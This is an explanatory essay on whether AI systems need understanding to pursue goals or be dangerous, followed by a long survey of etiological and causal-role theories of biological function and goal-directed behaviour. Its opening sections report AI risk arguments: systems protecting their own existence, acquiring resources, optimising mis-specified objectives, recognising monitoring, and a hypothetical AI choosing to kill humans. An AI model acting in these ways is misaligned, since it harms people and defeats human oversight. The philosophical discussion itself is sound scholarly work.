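# Can an AI system pursue goals and be dangerous without understanding? What teleosemantic theories of function imply

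## What is the dispute about danger and understanding?

Some philosophers and engineers hold that an AI system that understands nothing has no goals of its own, and so cannot threaten anyone the way a hostile person can. On their view a computer is a tool, and the harm it does traces back to the people who made or used it. Their opponents reply that a machine can steer events towards a terrible outcome whether or not it understands anything. The disagreement rests on an older question about what it takes to have a purpose. Philosophers of biology have worked on that question for decades, because hearts and wings seem to be for something although nobody designed them. One family of answers, etiological theories of function, explains what a thing is for by the history that put it there. Teleosemantics uses this kind of function to explain meaning.

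### Searle's argument

The philosopher John Searle put the sceptical case in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, an essay in the October 9, 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books. He was reviewing two books, one of them *Superintelligence* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that machines far more capable than people might end up destroying humanity. Searle thought there was no real danger of this. His reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

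1. A computer could threaten us by itself, and not merely as somebody's weapon, only if it had real motivation: beliefs and desires of its own.
2. Nothing has real motivation unless it is conscious.
3. Computers are not conscious, and running a program does not make them so.
4. Therefore no computer will threaten us by itself, and the only danger left is what people do with computers.

Searle finds it easy to imagine a conscious programmer making robots that kill every human they recognise, but he rules out a computer that sets out to kill people for reasons of its own. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, accepts this argument and concludes that our best computers are no more likely to rise up than our best tables and chairs.

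Searle bases his claim that computers are not conscious on a difference between how people and calculators add. In passages that New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) reprints, he says that a person who adds 2 and 2 is computing, whatever anyone else makes of it. A pocket calculator only goes through a series of electrical states, which count as addition because people interpret them that way. He accepts that an artificial brain might one day produce consciousness, just as an artificial heart pumps blood without muscle tissue, provided it duplicated the causes at work in real brains and did not just simulate them.

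Many experts now doubt this part of the case. *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 survey by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, reports that David Chalmers in 2023 put the chance of AI consciousness within a decade at about 25%, and that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a deeper disagreement about what consciousness depends on. That disagreement may last a long time, and most of Searle's critics have avoided it, denying instead that a machine needs real motivation to be a threat.

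Searle writes that if we fear a *maliciously motivated* superintelligence, then the malice has to be real, and without consciousness it can't be. This wording helps his critics, because even if he is right, it follows only that an unconscious machine is never malicious. He concludes that it is never dangerous by itself, which is a much bigger claim. That claim requires the assumption that machines could endanger us by themselves only through malice or some other genuine motive.

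The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, reached a similar conclusion a month later for different reasons. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he argued that being evil towards humans requires both intent and an understanding of human goals and behaviour, and that machines were probably centuries away from having them. His example was iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner. When its sensors pick up the sound of dirt in the suction system, it circles the spot until the noise drops below a threshold. But it doesn't distinguish people from other obstacles, and it doesn't know that houses exist.

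Brooks's objection is about what machines can do, so evidence can overturn it, and has already overturned part of it. He listed abilities that deep learning would not give a machine, including explaining how it knows something and working out what would follow if it were false. Current language models routinely do both. He also listed "intent" and overarching goals, but fluent answers don't settle whether a system has those.

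### The replies

Rob Bensinger replied to Brooks and Searle in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He points to two passages in Bostrom's book that Searle passes over. In one, Bostrom calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In the other, a footnote, Bostrom makes no assumption about whether such a machine could have "true intentionality". Unlike Searle, he thinks it could, but he considers the question irrelevant to the concerns of his book.

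The footnote is a fair but limited answer. Nobody can refute an argument by denying something it never assumed, but Bostrom still uses mental vocabulary. He describes a machine whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, and the reasons this goal would give it to collect resources and remove threats to itself. If these terms don't refer to real desires, their meaning still has to be explained.

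Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered a partial explanation in his own reply to the sceptics, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). The concern is the ability to make high-quality decisions, "not spooky emergent consciousness" (quoted in AI Impacts, *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*). He measures the quality of a decision by its expected utility, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the action. The system picks the action with the highest total. Russell sees two problems. The function that assigns the values may not match what people care about, which is very hard to pin down. And a sufficiently capable system will protect its own existence and acquire resources, because these help it succeed at its task.

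He adds a mathematical observation. If the state of the world depends on *n* variables and the objective includes only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, the optimiser will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a program that plans delivery routes and scores them only by time and fuel will send every lorry past a school at top speed if that saves ten seconds a day, because the score leaves out the children's safety. The effect depends on a trade-off between what the score includes and what it leaves out. Such trade-offs are common in the physical world, but without one, the optimiser does not push the omitted variable in any particular direction.

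In Russell's account, then, a machine that has search, a score and the power to act can cause disaster without any felt motive. He assumes, however, that a human designer specifies the score. He kept this assumption in a later New York Times article, where he wrote that machines "have no objectives of their own, we give them objectives" (quoted in The Lowdown, 2019). That describes the route planner well, but it is less clear how it applies to a system whose designers never wrote down an objective for it to consult.

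Bensinger answers Searle with three comparisons. Searle had said that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess, since it was not conscious of anything. Bensinger asks us to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue directs a robotic knight that can crush us. We would care about which outcomes the machine promotes and how well it promotes them, not whether it literally plays chess. An invasive species can likewise drive its competitors to extinction without hating them, so long as it has good strategies for seizing limited resources. The third case is a real event from 2012, when defective code in the trading algorithms of the firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and lost the company $440 million. This loss does not fit Searle's choice between a machine with motives and a human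 with bad intentions, because no machine bore the firm any malice and no person was misusing one.

These comparisons make it hard to believe that danger requires consciousness, but they do less to explain what it is for a system to have goals. Bensinger says that we can use "goals" as shorthand for the outcomes a system tends to produce, or rephrase to avoid the word. But those outcomes include by-products as well as what the system is working towards. Deep Blue produced heat more reliably than it produced wins, yet nobody would say that heating the room was one of its goals.

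The mathematician Olle Häggström argued the same side in more philosophical detail. Searle had admitted that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström argues that such a duplicate would contain structures that play the role of beliefs and desires, even if Searle is right that they are not real beliefs and desires. He calls them z-beliefs and z-desires, with "z" for zombie. If the human original can form a desire to wipe out humanity, the duplicate can form the matching z-desire, which would be just as dangerous. This is probably the hardest reply for Searle to answer, because it accepts everything he says about consciousness and relies on his own concession.

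A z-desire, however, is identified by the human desire it copies, and most AI systems are not copies of any human. Häggström's second example is a chess program that comes to favour doubling its rooks on a particular file, although no programmer programmed it to. He says that its ultimate z-desire is to win and that the z-desire about rooks grew out of tuning for success. That sounds right, but the program isn't copied from a human brain, so something else has to make winning the aim and doubling the rooks a means to it.

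Whether a system has goals affects how to stop it, even if the harm it does is the same either way. In Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, Jaron Lanier imagines cheap 3-D-printed assassination drones and asks whether it makes any difference if terrorists or an AI system send them out. He argues that the danger lies in the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and that a purely random process could do the same damage. He is right about the harm to the victims, but the difference matters to anyone trying to prevent it. If they block one route, a random process carries on as before, while a system with a goal looks for another. This is a practical reason to want an account of goals, regardless of whether the system feels anything.

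### Three senses of "understanding"

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, calls "think" and "intelligence" suitcase words, a term he borrows from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for words that carry many meanings. "Understanding" is another, and the two sides often mean different things by it.

"Understanding" can mean semantic content. A state has content if it is about something and can be wrong about it. A fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty is wrong, so its reading has content. Understanding can also mean comprehension, or grasping what some content means. A person shows comprehension by drawing consequences from what they have read and using it in situations the text never mentioned. Finally, understanding can mean consciousness, so that there is something it is like to be the one who understands.

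Searle's most famous thought experiment pulls these apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* dates it to 1980, and Searle (1990) used it against the idea that a machine could think just by virtue of running a program. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a large set of instructions in English. People outside pass in slips with Chinese sentences on them. He looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes as the instructions direct, and passes back replies that a Chinese speaker finds perfectly sensible. The slips have content, since they are sentences that can be true or false. The man is conscious. Yet he comprehends none of the Chinese. (Whether the room as a whole comprehends it is a long-running dispute, but few doubt this about the man.)

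Searle's 2014 argument is about consciousness, while Brooks's Roomba example is about comprehension, so a reply to one may not answer the other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, dismisses consciousness as unnecessary for safety concerns, but then asks whether a system can recognise when people are monitoring it, understand its own goals and plan accordingly, which requires comprehension or something close to it. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, makes a similar distinction. He attributes the belief that conscious AI means dangerous AI to a confusion of consciousness with intelligence.

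There is at least one argument that consciousness does matter to safety. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks*, a November 2026 paper in favour of building AI that is provably not conscious, warns that a system which believed itself conscious might conclude that morality favours AI over people, even to the point of killing all humans. But the danger in this scenario comes from the system's belief that it is conscious, which could be false. The system would need states about itself and the ability to reason from them, so the scenario depends on content and comprehension more than on consciousness.

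### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something, which thoughts, sentences and desires can have. The term has no special connection with intending to do something. The red line on a map is about a road only because map-makers and readers treat it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A traveller's thought about the road seems to need no one else to interpret it, and if so, its intentionality is original.

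Searle counts everything in a computer as derived. Luciano Floridi, the author of the other book under review, wrote to the magazine to protest, though he agreed that digital systems can neither think nor know. He was interested in how machines "no cleverer than a toaster" were outperforming people in more and more tasks. Searle answered that information exists in its original form only in conscious minds, and that books, computers and temperature gauges hold it in a derivative form.

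Russell's remark about objectives fits this scheme, because if people give machines their objectives, then machines have goals in the way that maps have meanings. As the route planner shows, derived goals don't guarantee safety. But the scheme runs into trouble when a machine competently pursues something that nobody wanted. We know that a calculator that gives wrong answers is broken because we know what its maker intended. When a chess program comes up with its own plan, it isn't broken, even though its maker's intentions don't include that plan. The way developers produce modern AI systems shows how common this situation is.

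### How developers train a neural network

A neural network turns an input into an output using a fixed series of arithmetic operations and many numbers, called weights. The weights start out more or less random, so the output is useless at first. Training is an automatic procedure that changes the weights.

In supervised learning, developers supply examples with the right answers. Russell's example, in Ford's interview *Stuart J. Russell*, is photographs with labels such as "boat", "Dalmatian" and "bowl of cherries". The training program gives the network a photograph and measures how far its output is from the label. It then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight accordingly. After many rounds, the network can usually classify photographs it was not trained on.

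In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule responds to the system's actions with a number, called the reward, rather than the right answer. The training program adjusts the weights so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely in similar situations. Häggström's chess program learns similarly. It plays fast games against versions of itself and shifts its parameters towards the values that seem to win. Chatbot developers combine the two methods. As *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* describes, they first train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, where the text itself supplies the right answer. Then they use reinforcement learning to favour responses that suit a helpful assistant.

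In each case people choose the data, the scoring rule and the procedure, but not the weights, and they often cannot tell from the weights what the system will do in a new situation. The chess system puts rooks on the c-file because positions of that kind tended to lead to wins in earlier games, not because its developers intended it.

Searle could reply that what a thing is for depends on somebody who takes it that way. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), which New Savanna also excerpts, he lists computation among the "observer-relative, functional phenomena". His own example of the heart makes this view somewhat harder to defend. Ned O'Gorman noted in The Hedgehog Review (2014) that Searle's artificial heart has to pump blood but apparently need not skip a beat in terror or grow stronger with exercise. Something distinguishes pumping from everything else that hearts do. Hearts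 were pumping long before anyone thought about them, and a theory of function has to settle whether pumping was already their purpose then, without a mind behind it.

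## What makes an effect a function?

A heart pumps blood, but it also thumps, adds weight to the chest and casts a shadow on an X-ray. Only pumping is its function, or what the heart is for. The other effects are things it happens to do. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle argues that this difference depends on observers. He imagines people who value glorifying God by making thumping noises above all else. For them, he says, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one.

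Doctors sorted effects in this way for centuries without settling on a criterion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, the second-century physician Galen explained each part of the body by what it did for the activities of the whole organism. A natural first guess is that an organ's function is whichever of its effects is useful. The philosopher Carl Hempel refined this guess in 1959. On his account, the heartbeat's function is to circulate blood, not to make heart sounds, because circulation secures conditions that the organism needs for its "proper working".

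Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, pointed out that this is circular, since an organism is in proper working order when its parts can perform their functions. Defining "proper working" as health and survival avoids the circularity but gives wrong answers. Breeding kills salmon of some species, yet their sex organs have a function. Adrenaline speeds up the metabolism, which helps overweight people burn off harmful fat, but we don't consider slimming its function. The heart's thump also aids health, because doctors listen to it to diagnose heart disease.

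### Wright's two clauses

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed to ask why a thing is there instead of how much good it does. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits him with reorienting the whole debate, and gives the analysis in Wright's later wording. The function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

- (a) X is there because it does Z; and
- (b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

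Hearts are there because they pump blood, and blood circulates because hearts are there, so pumping satisfies both clauses. Thumping satisfies only (b), since it results from having a heart but no animal has a heart because hearts thump. On Wright's view, Searle's worshippers would be wrong about the heart's function however much they valued the noise, unless they started breeding animals for loud hearts.

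Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, notes that clause (a) can be true of a heart in two ways. Your heart is there now because it kept you alive a minute ago, and hearts in general are there because they kept your ancestors alive.

In the second way, the effects of earlier traits help explain later ones, though it can look as if an effect reaches back in time to produce its own cause. Garson takes up this puzzle in later work, using the example of zebra stripes, which seem to be for keeping off biting flies. In the past, flies avoided landing on stripes, so striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones, which is part of the reason there are striped zebras now. The flies that a zebra deters today can't explain why it has stripes.

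The same clauses apply to artefacts. A can opener is in the drawer because it opens cans, and the opened cans are a consequence of its being there. Someone consciously planned the can opener, but a plan is only one way of making clause (a) true. Neither clause refers to a mind, so hearts and can openers have functions in the same sense.

Clause (b) is needed for cases like Wright's example of oxygen in the blood. The oxygen is there because it binds to haemoglobin, so binding satisfies clause (a). But binding is how the oxygen gets there, not a result of its being there, so it fails clause (b). Helping to release energy satisfies both clauses.

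Earlier definitions of function had been much longer. Godfrey-Smith suggests that Wright could make do with two lines because he had dropped an assumption about explanation. Hempel held that to explain why the heart is there, one must be able to deduce its presence from facts about circulation and the body. One can't, because an artificial pump would also do the job. Wright asked for less: an explanation need only rule out some alternatives or make them less likely. He also insisted on the difference between a function and a lucky benefit, so that an effect which happens to serve some goal isn't a function unless it helps to explain why the thing is there. (He analysed goal-directed behaviour separately, so a heart can have a function without pursuing anything.)

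### Boorse's leaking hose

Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 that too many effects qualify as functions under Wright's two clauses. In one of his cases, a hose in a laboratory springs a leak and gives off a noxious chemical, and every scientist who tries to seal it breathes the fumes and passes out. The leak is still there because it knocks out scientists, and knocking them out is a consequence of the leak. Under Wright's clauses, that makes knocking out scientists the leak's function, which is absurd. Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's cases, in which a small rock holds up a larger one in a fast stream. The small rock would wash away without the larger one on top of it, so it is there because it holds up the larger rock, but holding up the larger rock is not its function.

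In both cases, a thing stays where it is because of one of its own effects. Hearts do this too, but they also have a history of selection. Some earlier hearts pumped better than others, and the animals that had them left more descendants, whose hearts were similar. The leak wasn't copied from earlier leaks that overcame scientists, and it wasn't selected over leaks that didn't.

Karen Neander in 1983 and Ruth Millikan in 1984 independently concluded that functions require a history of selection, and Millikan also required copying. Wright's idea with the selection requirement added is the standard modern form of the etiological theory, which Amundson and Lauder call the selected effect account in *Function without purpose*. A trait's selected effect is an effect for which natural selection, or a similar process, favoured the trait.

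Other philosophers kept the idea of self-maintenance but added a condition weaker than selection. Gerhard Schlosser proposed in 1998 that a state has a function only if it can keep itself going by different routes in different circumstances, which a hole in a hose cannot. Garson objects that panic disorder also keeps itself going by more than one route. An attack makes people watch for odd bodily sensations, and misreading one can set off another attack. It also makes them avoid situations in which they could have learned that the sensations were harmless. Yet doctors regard panic attacks as something going wrong, not as serving a function.

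Wright suggested another repair in later work, which is to require that the effect do some good. This excludes a leak in a hose, because nothing is good or bad for a hose. But the repair needs an account of what makes something good for a system, and Garson suspects that no value-free account can explain this. The repair would suit Searle, who thinks that functions depend on values.

Selection theories also face awkward cases, in which things are selected but don't seem to have functions. Mark Bedau argued in 1991 that clay crystals can go through something like natural selection, with some kinds spreading faster than others, but no one thinks that a crystal which fails to split has malfunctioned. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates ball bearings and, through a quirk of its design, duplicates smooth ones more often than rough ones. Garson discusses both cases and shows that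 dropping the requirement of copying doesn't help. Hard rocks on a beach would then count as selected over soft ones because they last longer, but their hardness isn't for withstanding erosion.

Keeping the requirement also has a drawback. When an animal learns, a brain state may come to control its movements because of what that state indicates about the world. Godfrey-Smith observes that such a state fits Wright's formula but is hard to see as one of a line of copies. So requiring copying and selection excludes the hose, but it leaves open how to treat something shaped by learning.

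### Proper functions, direct and derived

Millikan's definition has a second part that reaches some of these cases. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives it in a rough form; the full version takes up two chapters of her 1984 book. "Proper" here means "its own", as in "property", and carries no suggestion of correctness. An item A has F as a proper function if, more or less, it meets one of two conditions:

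1. A is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that performed F, partly thanks to the features that A has copied from them, and A exists because they performed it.
2. A is the product of a device that has F as its own proper function and that, in circumstances like these, normally gets F done by producing an item like A.

The definition is recursive because the second condition uses the notion it helps to define. To find the source of a function of the second kind, one traces it back from product to producer until reaching something that meets the first condition.

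The heart meets the first condition directly. Your heart has chambers, valves and muscle like those of your ancestors because you carry copies of their genes. Those features let their hearts pump blood, which kept your ancestors alive long enough to have children. So your heart exists partly because earlier hearts pumped. Those hearts also thumped, but the thumping did nothing to spread the genes.

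Millikan's best-known example of the second condition is the chameleon. (The example is simplified, since real chameleons change colour largely to signal to each other and to control their temperature.) Suppose a chameleon sits on a tartan blanket and its skin takes on a red and green check that no chameleon has ever shown before. The pattern isn't copied from an earlier one, so the first condition gives it no function. But the mechanism that arranges the pigment in the skin does meet the first condition, since it exists because earlier mechanisms of its type hid their owners by matching the skin to whatever was underneath. On the blanket, it does the same job by producing the tartan pattern, so the pattern has a derived proper function, which is to hide this chameleon on this blanket.

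A derived function can be entirely new, but it still depends on history. Something can also have a derived function that it cannot perform. If the mechanism is diseased and produces polka dots when the animal is sitting on tartan, the dots still have the function of hiding the animal. Millikan considers this point very important, because a device that produces new things will sometimes produce bad ones, and the theory has to count them as failures.

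The second condition also covers inventions. A can opener built on a completely new principle is still a can opener, even if it looks like no earlier one and doesn't work, because that is what its inventor was trying to make. On Millikan's view, the inventor's intention itself has a proper function, which matches what the inventor consciously intends. Searle explains the functions of things by the conscious purposes that confer them, whereas Millikan treats conscious purposes as a special case of functions that no mind conferred.

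An item can have a direct function and a derived function that conflict. Garson reports Millikan's 2005 example of the words "pass the salt". Their direct function is to get a hearer to pass the salt, presumably because people keep using them for that reason. When a speaker says them sarcastically, for some other purpose, that utterance has a derived function contrary to the direct one. Millikan accepts such conflicts, and so does Garson, who compares them to a person holding two contradictory beliefs.

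### Defining the thing or the word

William Harvey worked out what the heart does in the seventeenth century, before anyone had heard of natural selection. Wright, Boorse and several others used this against any definition of function that mentions evolution. They argued that if Harvey could know the heart's function without the theory, the theory can't be part of what "function" means.

Millikan agrees that it isn't part of the meaning in their sense, but she doesn't think this matters, because she is giving a theoretical definition, like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O. People drank water for thousands of years without knowing its composition, and their ignorance doesn't count against the chemist's definition. In the same way, Harvey could identify the heart's function without knowing what functions are. People recognise purpose by its marks, such as complicated parts that fit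 together or behaviour that keeps correcting itself. These marks are excellent evidence that something has a proper function, but they aren't what gives it that function, just as litmus paper turning red is excellent evidence that a liquid is acidic but isn't what makes it acidic.

This approach makes her less vulnerable to imaginary counterexamples. She accepts that if an exact double of you formed by chance, its heart would have no function, even if most people would say that it did. But she has to defend the claim that nothing in the actual world shows the marks of purpose without having the right kind of history. Her definition could also have failed to pick out a single kind of thing, just as "jade" turned out to name two chemically distinct stones.

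Garson also treats the selected-effects theory as a theoretical definition, but he thinks it must still largely fit scientific usage. A definition of water that didn't fit most of what scientists call water would define something else. So the cases of the crystals and the rocks still matter to him. Biologists don't speak of rocks as malfunctioning, and a theory on which rocks could malfunction has probably picked out the wrong process.

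### Neander's selected effects

Neander (2022) disagrees with Millikan, arguing in *Functions as Selected Effects*, first printed in 1991, that conceptual analysis has an important role in the philosophy of science. She analyses the concept of function that present-day biologists use, and they do have natural selection in mind when they talk about functions. She leaves the question of what Harvey had in mind to historians.

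Buller quotes Neander's definition in *Etiological theories*. In plainer words, the function of an organism's part is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. Neander and Millikan agree about hearts, but Neander's definition covers only the parts of living things, while Millikan's also covers words, customs and tools.

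Since Neander appeals to what biologists mean by "function", evidence about how they use the word can count against her. Godfrey-Smith notes that researchers in biochemistry, developmental biology and much of neuroscience often talk about functions without referring to selection. For the fields where her account works best, he proposes counting only the effects that explain why a trait has lasted through recent selection. These may differ from the effects that first made the trait common. Feathers, for example, may have spread because they kept animals warm and stayed because they helped birds to fly.

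Cummins made a more basic objection before either Neander or Millikan had published. Many single-celled organisms that live in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels the water that seeps in. Related marine species also have one, though they have no excess water to expel. Both kinds have the vacuole because their inherited genetic plan specifies it, and they would have it whatever it did for them. Selection can eliminate bad plans, but it doesn't create the plans. Cummins concludes that what the vacuole does can't explain why these organisms have it.

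Garson grants much of this. He doubts that selection explains why a particular zebra, Amadi, has stripes, since that depends on Amadi's genes and development. But selection helps explain why stripes are common among zebras, and he thinks this is what biologists are usually explaining when they cite a function. This reply seems good, though it means that statements about function primarily explain facts about populations rather than facts about a single organ.

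### Malfunction

A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but it is still a heart and pumping is still its function. Otherwise there would be nothing wrong with it. Likewise, a mating display that attracts no mate is still a mating display. Millikan takes the characteristic mark of purpose to be that a thing can have a purpose without fulfilling it. If function were a matter of what something does now, or could do, pumping would not be the diseased heart's function. Defining function by what is typical doesn't solve the problem either, because most mating displays may well fail to attract a mate.

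An etiological theory avoids the difficulty. Garson explains that a trait's function depends on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition, so a trait can easily have a function it cannot perform. He compares having a function to being a sibling, which is also a fact about the past and does not depend on how someone behaves now.

A function therefore sets a norm, meaning only a standard that a thing can fall short of. Krohs writes in *Function* that physicists stopped judging things by such standards after the Renaissance, while biologists still do. Unlike a comet that breaks up near the sun, a heart that stops has malfunctioned, because earlier hearts spread by pumping, even though no one intended hearts to pump. The standard also need not serve anyone's interests. Garson is willing to say that the mechanisms by which a tumour resists treatment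 have a function for the tumour, though the patient would be much better off if they failed.

Searle could answer that "failed" is our word, and that all we find in nature is a heart that used to pump and no longer does. Bourgeois (2014) makes a related complaint in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts* that etiological theorists claim a strong kind of purpose and normativity that has no metaphysical support. This would be a serious problem if they thought hearts ought to pump in the way people ought to keep promises, but Garson claims only that a thing with a function can malfunction. The heart's history is enough to support that claim, and the history would be the same if nobody had ever studied hearts.

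### Cummins's causal-role functions

Cummins wanted instead to explain how a complicated system does what it does. He compares organisms to an assembly line. To explain how the line can produce a car, we divide the work into simpler tasks and show how they add up. A worker can do many things, such as whistle, but the worker's function on the line is the task we cite to explain how the line makes cars. Similarly, we cite the heart's ability to pump when we explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body.

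His definition, slightly simplified, assumes that a system *s* has some capacity and that *A* is an analysis of how *s* comes to have it. Relative to *A*, the function of a part *x* in *s* is to do F if and only if *x* can do F in *s*, and *A* adequately explains the capacity of *s* partly by citing *x*'s ability to do F.

These causal-role functions don't depend on history. Harvey could discover one by experiment, and an engineer can identify them from a circuit diagram. They suit physiologists and neuroscientists, who often want to know how an organ works before they know how it evolved. A trait can also have such a function when it first appears, before selection has acted on it.

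On Cummins's account, functions depend on which capacity we set out to explain. If we wanted to explain the throbbing noise of the circulatory system, it seems that the heart's function would be to throb. Cummins replies that this analysis has almost no point, because it explains a noise by other noises. An analysis is more worthwhile when the abilities of the parts are simpler than the ability of the whole and different in kind from it, and when the organisation of the parts explains much of that ability. He admits that whether it is appropriate to talk of functions is therefore a matter of degree.

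Millikan points out that on this definition clouds arguably have the function of making rain, as part of the water cycle, though they have no purpose. She thinks Cummins has defined what it is to *function as* something, while she has defined what it is to *have* a function, so she doesn't conclude that he is mistaken. For example, a rock can function as a paperweight without having the function of holding down paper.

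The difference matters most when something breaks. Cummins says that a thing can have the function of pumping in a system only if it can pump there. A heart that can't pump therefore lacks that function, so it can't be malfunctioning by failing to pump. He allows that people also speak of what a device was meant to do, but he considers this irrelevant to most scientific analysis. Godfrey-Smith thinks that Cummins can still account for malfunction by comparison, since a heart malfunctions if it can't do what other hearts do in the systems we are explaining. That works when most hearts are healthy, but if an epidemic blinded every member of a species, their eyes would surely have failed even though no working eyes remained for comparison. The comparison also assumes that we can already classify a useless lump of muscle as a heart, and Millikan argues that we need to appeal to history to do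 this.

Godfrey-Smith recommends keeping both kinds of function and keeping them distinct. He illustrates the difference with an example from the biologist Richard Levins. In many invertebrates, warmth speeds up development and produces smaller adults. Fruit flies need to be larger where the air is dry, because larger flies lose moisture less easily. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid and the cooler ones dry, so the flies grow large where they need to. Around Puerto Rico, the hot places are dry, so the flies are small where they should be large. The chemistry that links warmth to size is an unavoidable result of the flies' biology. In the Middle East it plays a causal role in protecting them from dry air, but it isn't there because it protects them, so on Wright's account the protection is luck and not the chemistry's function.

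## When does something with functions also have goals?

Wright, who explained a thing's function by asking why it is there, treated goals separately, holding that functions belong mostly to things and goals to behaviour. A windpipe has a function, but it doesn't do anything that could be aimed at an outcome. When people say that a cat or a guided missile has a goal, they are describing its behaviour, and they would have no reason to say so if it never moved.

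Behaviour can have a function too, which need not be the same as its goal. Wright's example, from his 1973 paper on functions, is a freshwater plankton that changes its depth over the course of the day. It sinks when the sun is strong and rises when the light fades, so the light around it stays roughly constant. Wright says that constant light is the goal of this behaviour. Experimenters can check this with lamps, because the animals adjust their depth to artificial light as well. The function of the behaviour is to keep the animals' oxygen supply constant. The amount of oxygen in the water normally varies with the sunlight, so an animal that keeps to one level of brightness gets a steady supply. (Biologists today usually explain such migrations as a way of hiding from fish that hunt by sight, but this only replaces one function with another. The goal could still be constant light.)

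An experimenter can also use a lamp to make the goal and the function conflict. Suppose the lamp lights a tank so that the brightness the plankton seek is in water with little oxygen. The plankton will swim there, and if the lamp moves they will follow it. Their behaviour achieves its goal of reaching that brightness but fails in its function of bringing them to oxygen. Someone who knew only why the behaviour evolved would have predicted that they would go where the oxygen was.

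### Wright's analysis of goal-directed behaviour

Wright published his analysis of goals in "Explanation and Teleology" (1972) and returned to it in a book four years later. Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, sets it beside his formula for functions, which it closely resembles. A system S does B for the sake of G if and only if:

- (i) B tends to bring about G; and
- (ii) B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

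A cat scratches at the door to be let out. Scratching tends to get the door opened because it makes the owner get up, and the cat scratches because of this tendency. If nobody had ever responded, it would have given up long ago. Scratching also wears away the paint, and does so more reliably than it opens the door. But the effect on the paint isn't why the cat scratches, so ruining the paint isn't its goal. The second clause therefore excludes side effects, which would count as goals under Bensinger's suggestion that a system's goals are the outcomes it tends to produce. Deep Blue tended to produce heat, but it didn't choose its moves because they produced heat, so producing heat wasn't its goal.

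The word "tends" allows for failure. If the owner isn't home, the cat still scratches for the sake of getting out, although the door stays shut. The tendency already exists when the cat starts scratching, so the explanation doesn't need a future event to cause a present one. Koons (1998) finds the same analysis in the philosopher Charles Taylor's 1964 work.

Nissen (2022), in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, objects that intentional human action doesn't fit the pattern. Wright thought that we describe animals and machines in terms borrowed from human action, but if human action lacks the pattern, those descriptions can't have borrowed it. The objection fits someone who tries a new route to the station because they *believe* it is quicker. They would take it even if it were slower, so its real tendency to save time doesn't explain their choice. Nissen seems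 right about plans that people form in their heads, but the objection is weaker against Wright's account of the cat, whose behaviour does depend on what scratching has actually achieved.

The plankton are a harder case for Wright. Natural selection presumably favoured their swimming because it kept the light constant and thereby kept the oxygen constant. Both outcomes therefore satisfy both clauses, and the formula gives no reason to call light the goal and oxygen only the function. The lamp experiment singles out light by showing what each animal's movements adjust to. So the "because" in clause (ii) needs narrowing. Fred Dretske, an American philosopher who worked on information and the mind, narrowed it to what an individual has learned.

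### Dretske's learning requirement

Dretske thought that an action is behaviour that thought controls, and that it isn't enough for the thought and the behaviour to occur together. "The thinking must explain the doing", he wrote in a 1999 article quoted in *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer 2007). If a driver sees a dog in the road and at that moment a cramp pushes their foot onto the brake, the driver has thought about the dog and the car has stopped, but the driver hasn't acted.

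To show how thinking can explain what we do, Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates them with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature in the house falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The triggering cause is the fall in temperature, which sets the process off. The structuring cause is the work of the person who wired the thermostat, which explains why it turns on the heater and not the washing machine. Dretske thought that when we explain an action by someone's reasons, we are giving a structuring cause, because we are saying how the person came to be "wired" so that a particular state leads to a particular movement.

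In a thermostat somebody else does the wiring. In an agent, according to Dretske, learning does it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states the resulting theory as three conditions. Outputs of type B are actions only if:

1. the system has internal states of some type R that are correlated with a feature E of its environment;
2. the system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state; and
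3. it learns this partly because R-states are correlated with E.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some red pellets and they taste good. This experience strengthens the connection between the visual state and pecking because the state occurs when red pellets are present. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would have brought the bird no more food than any other pecking.

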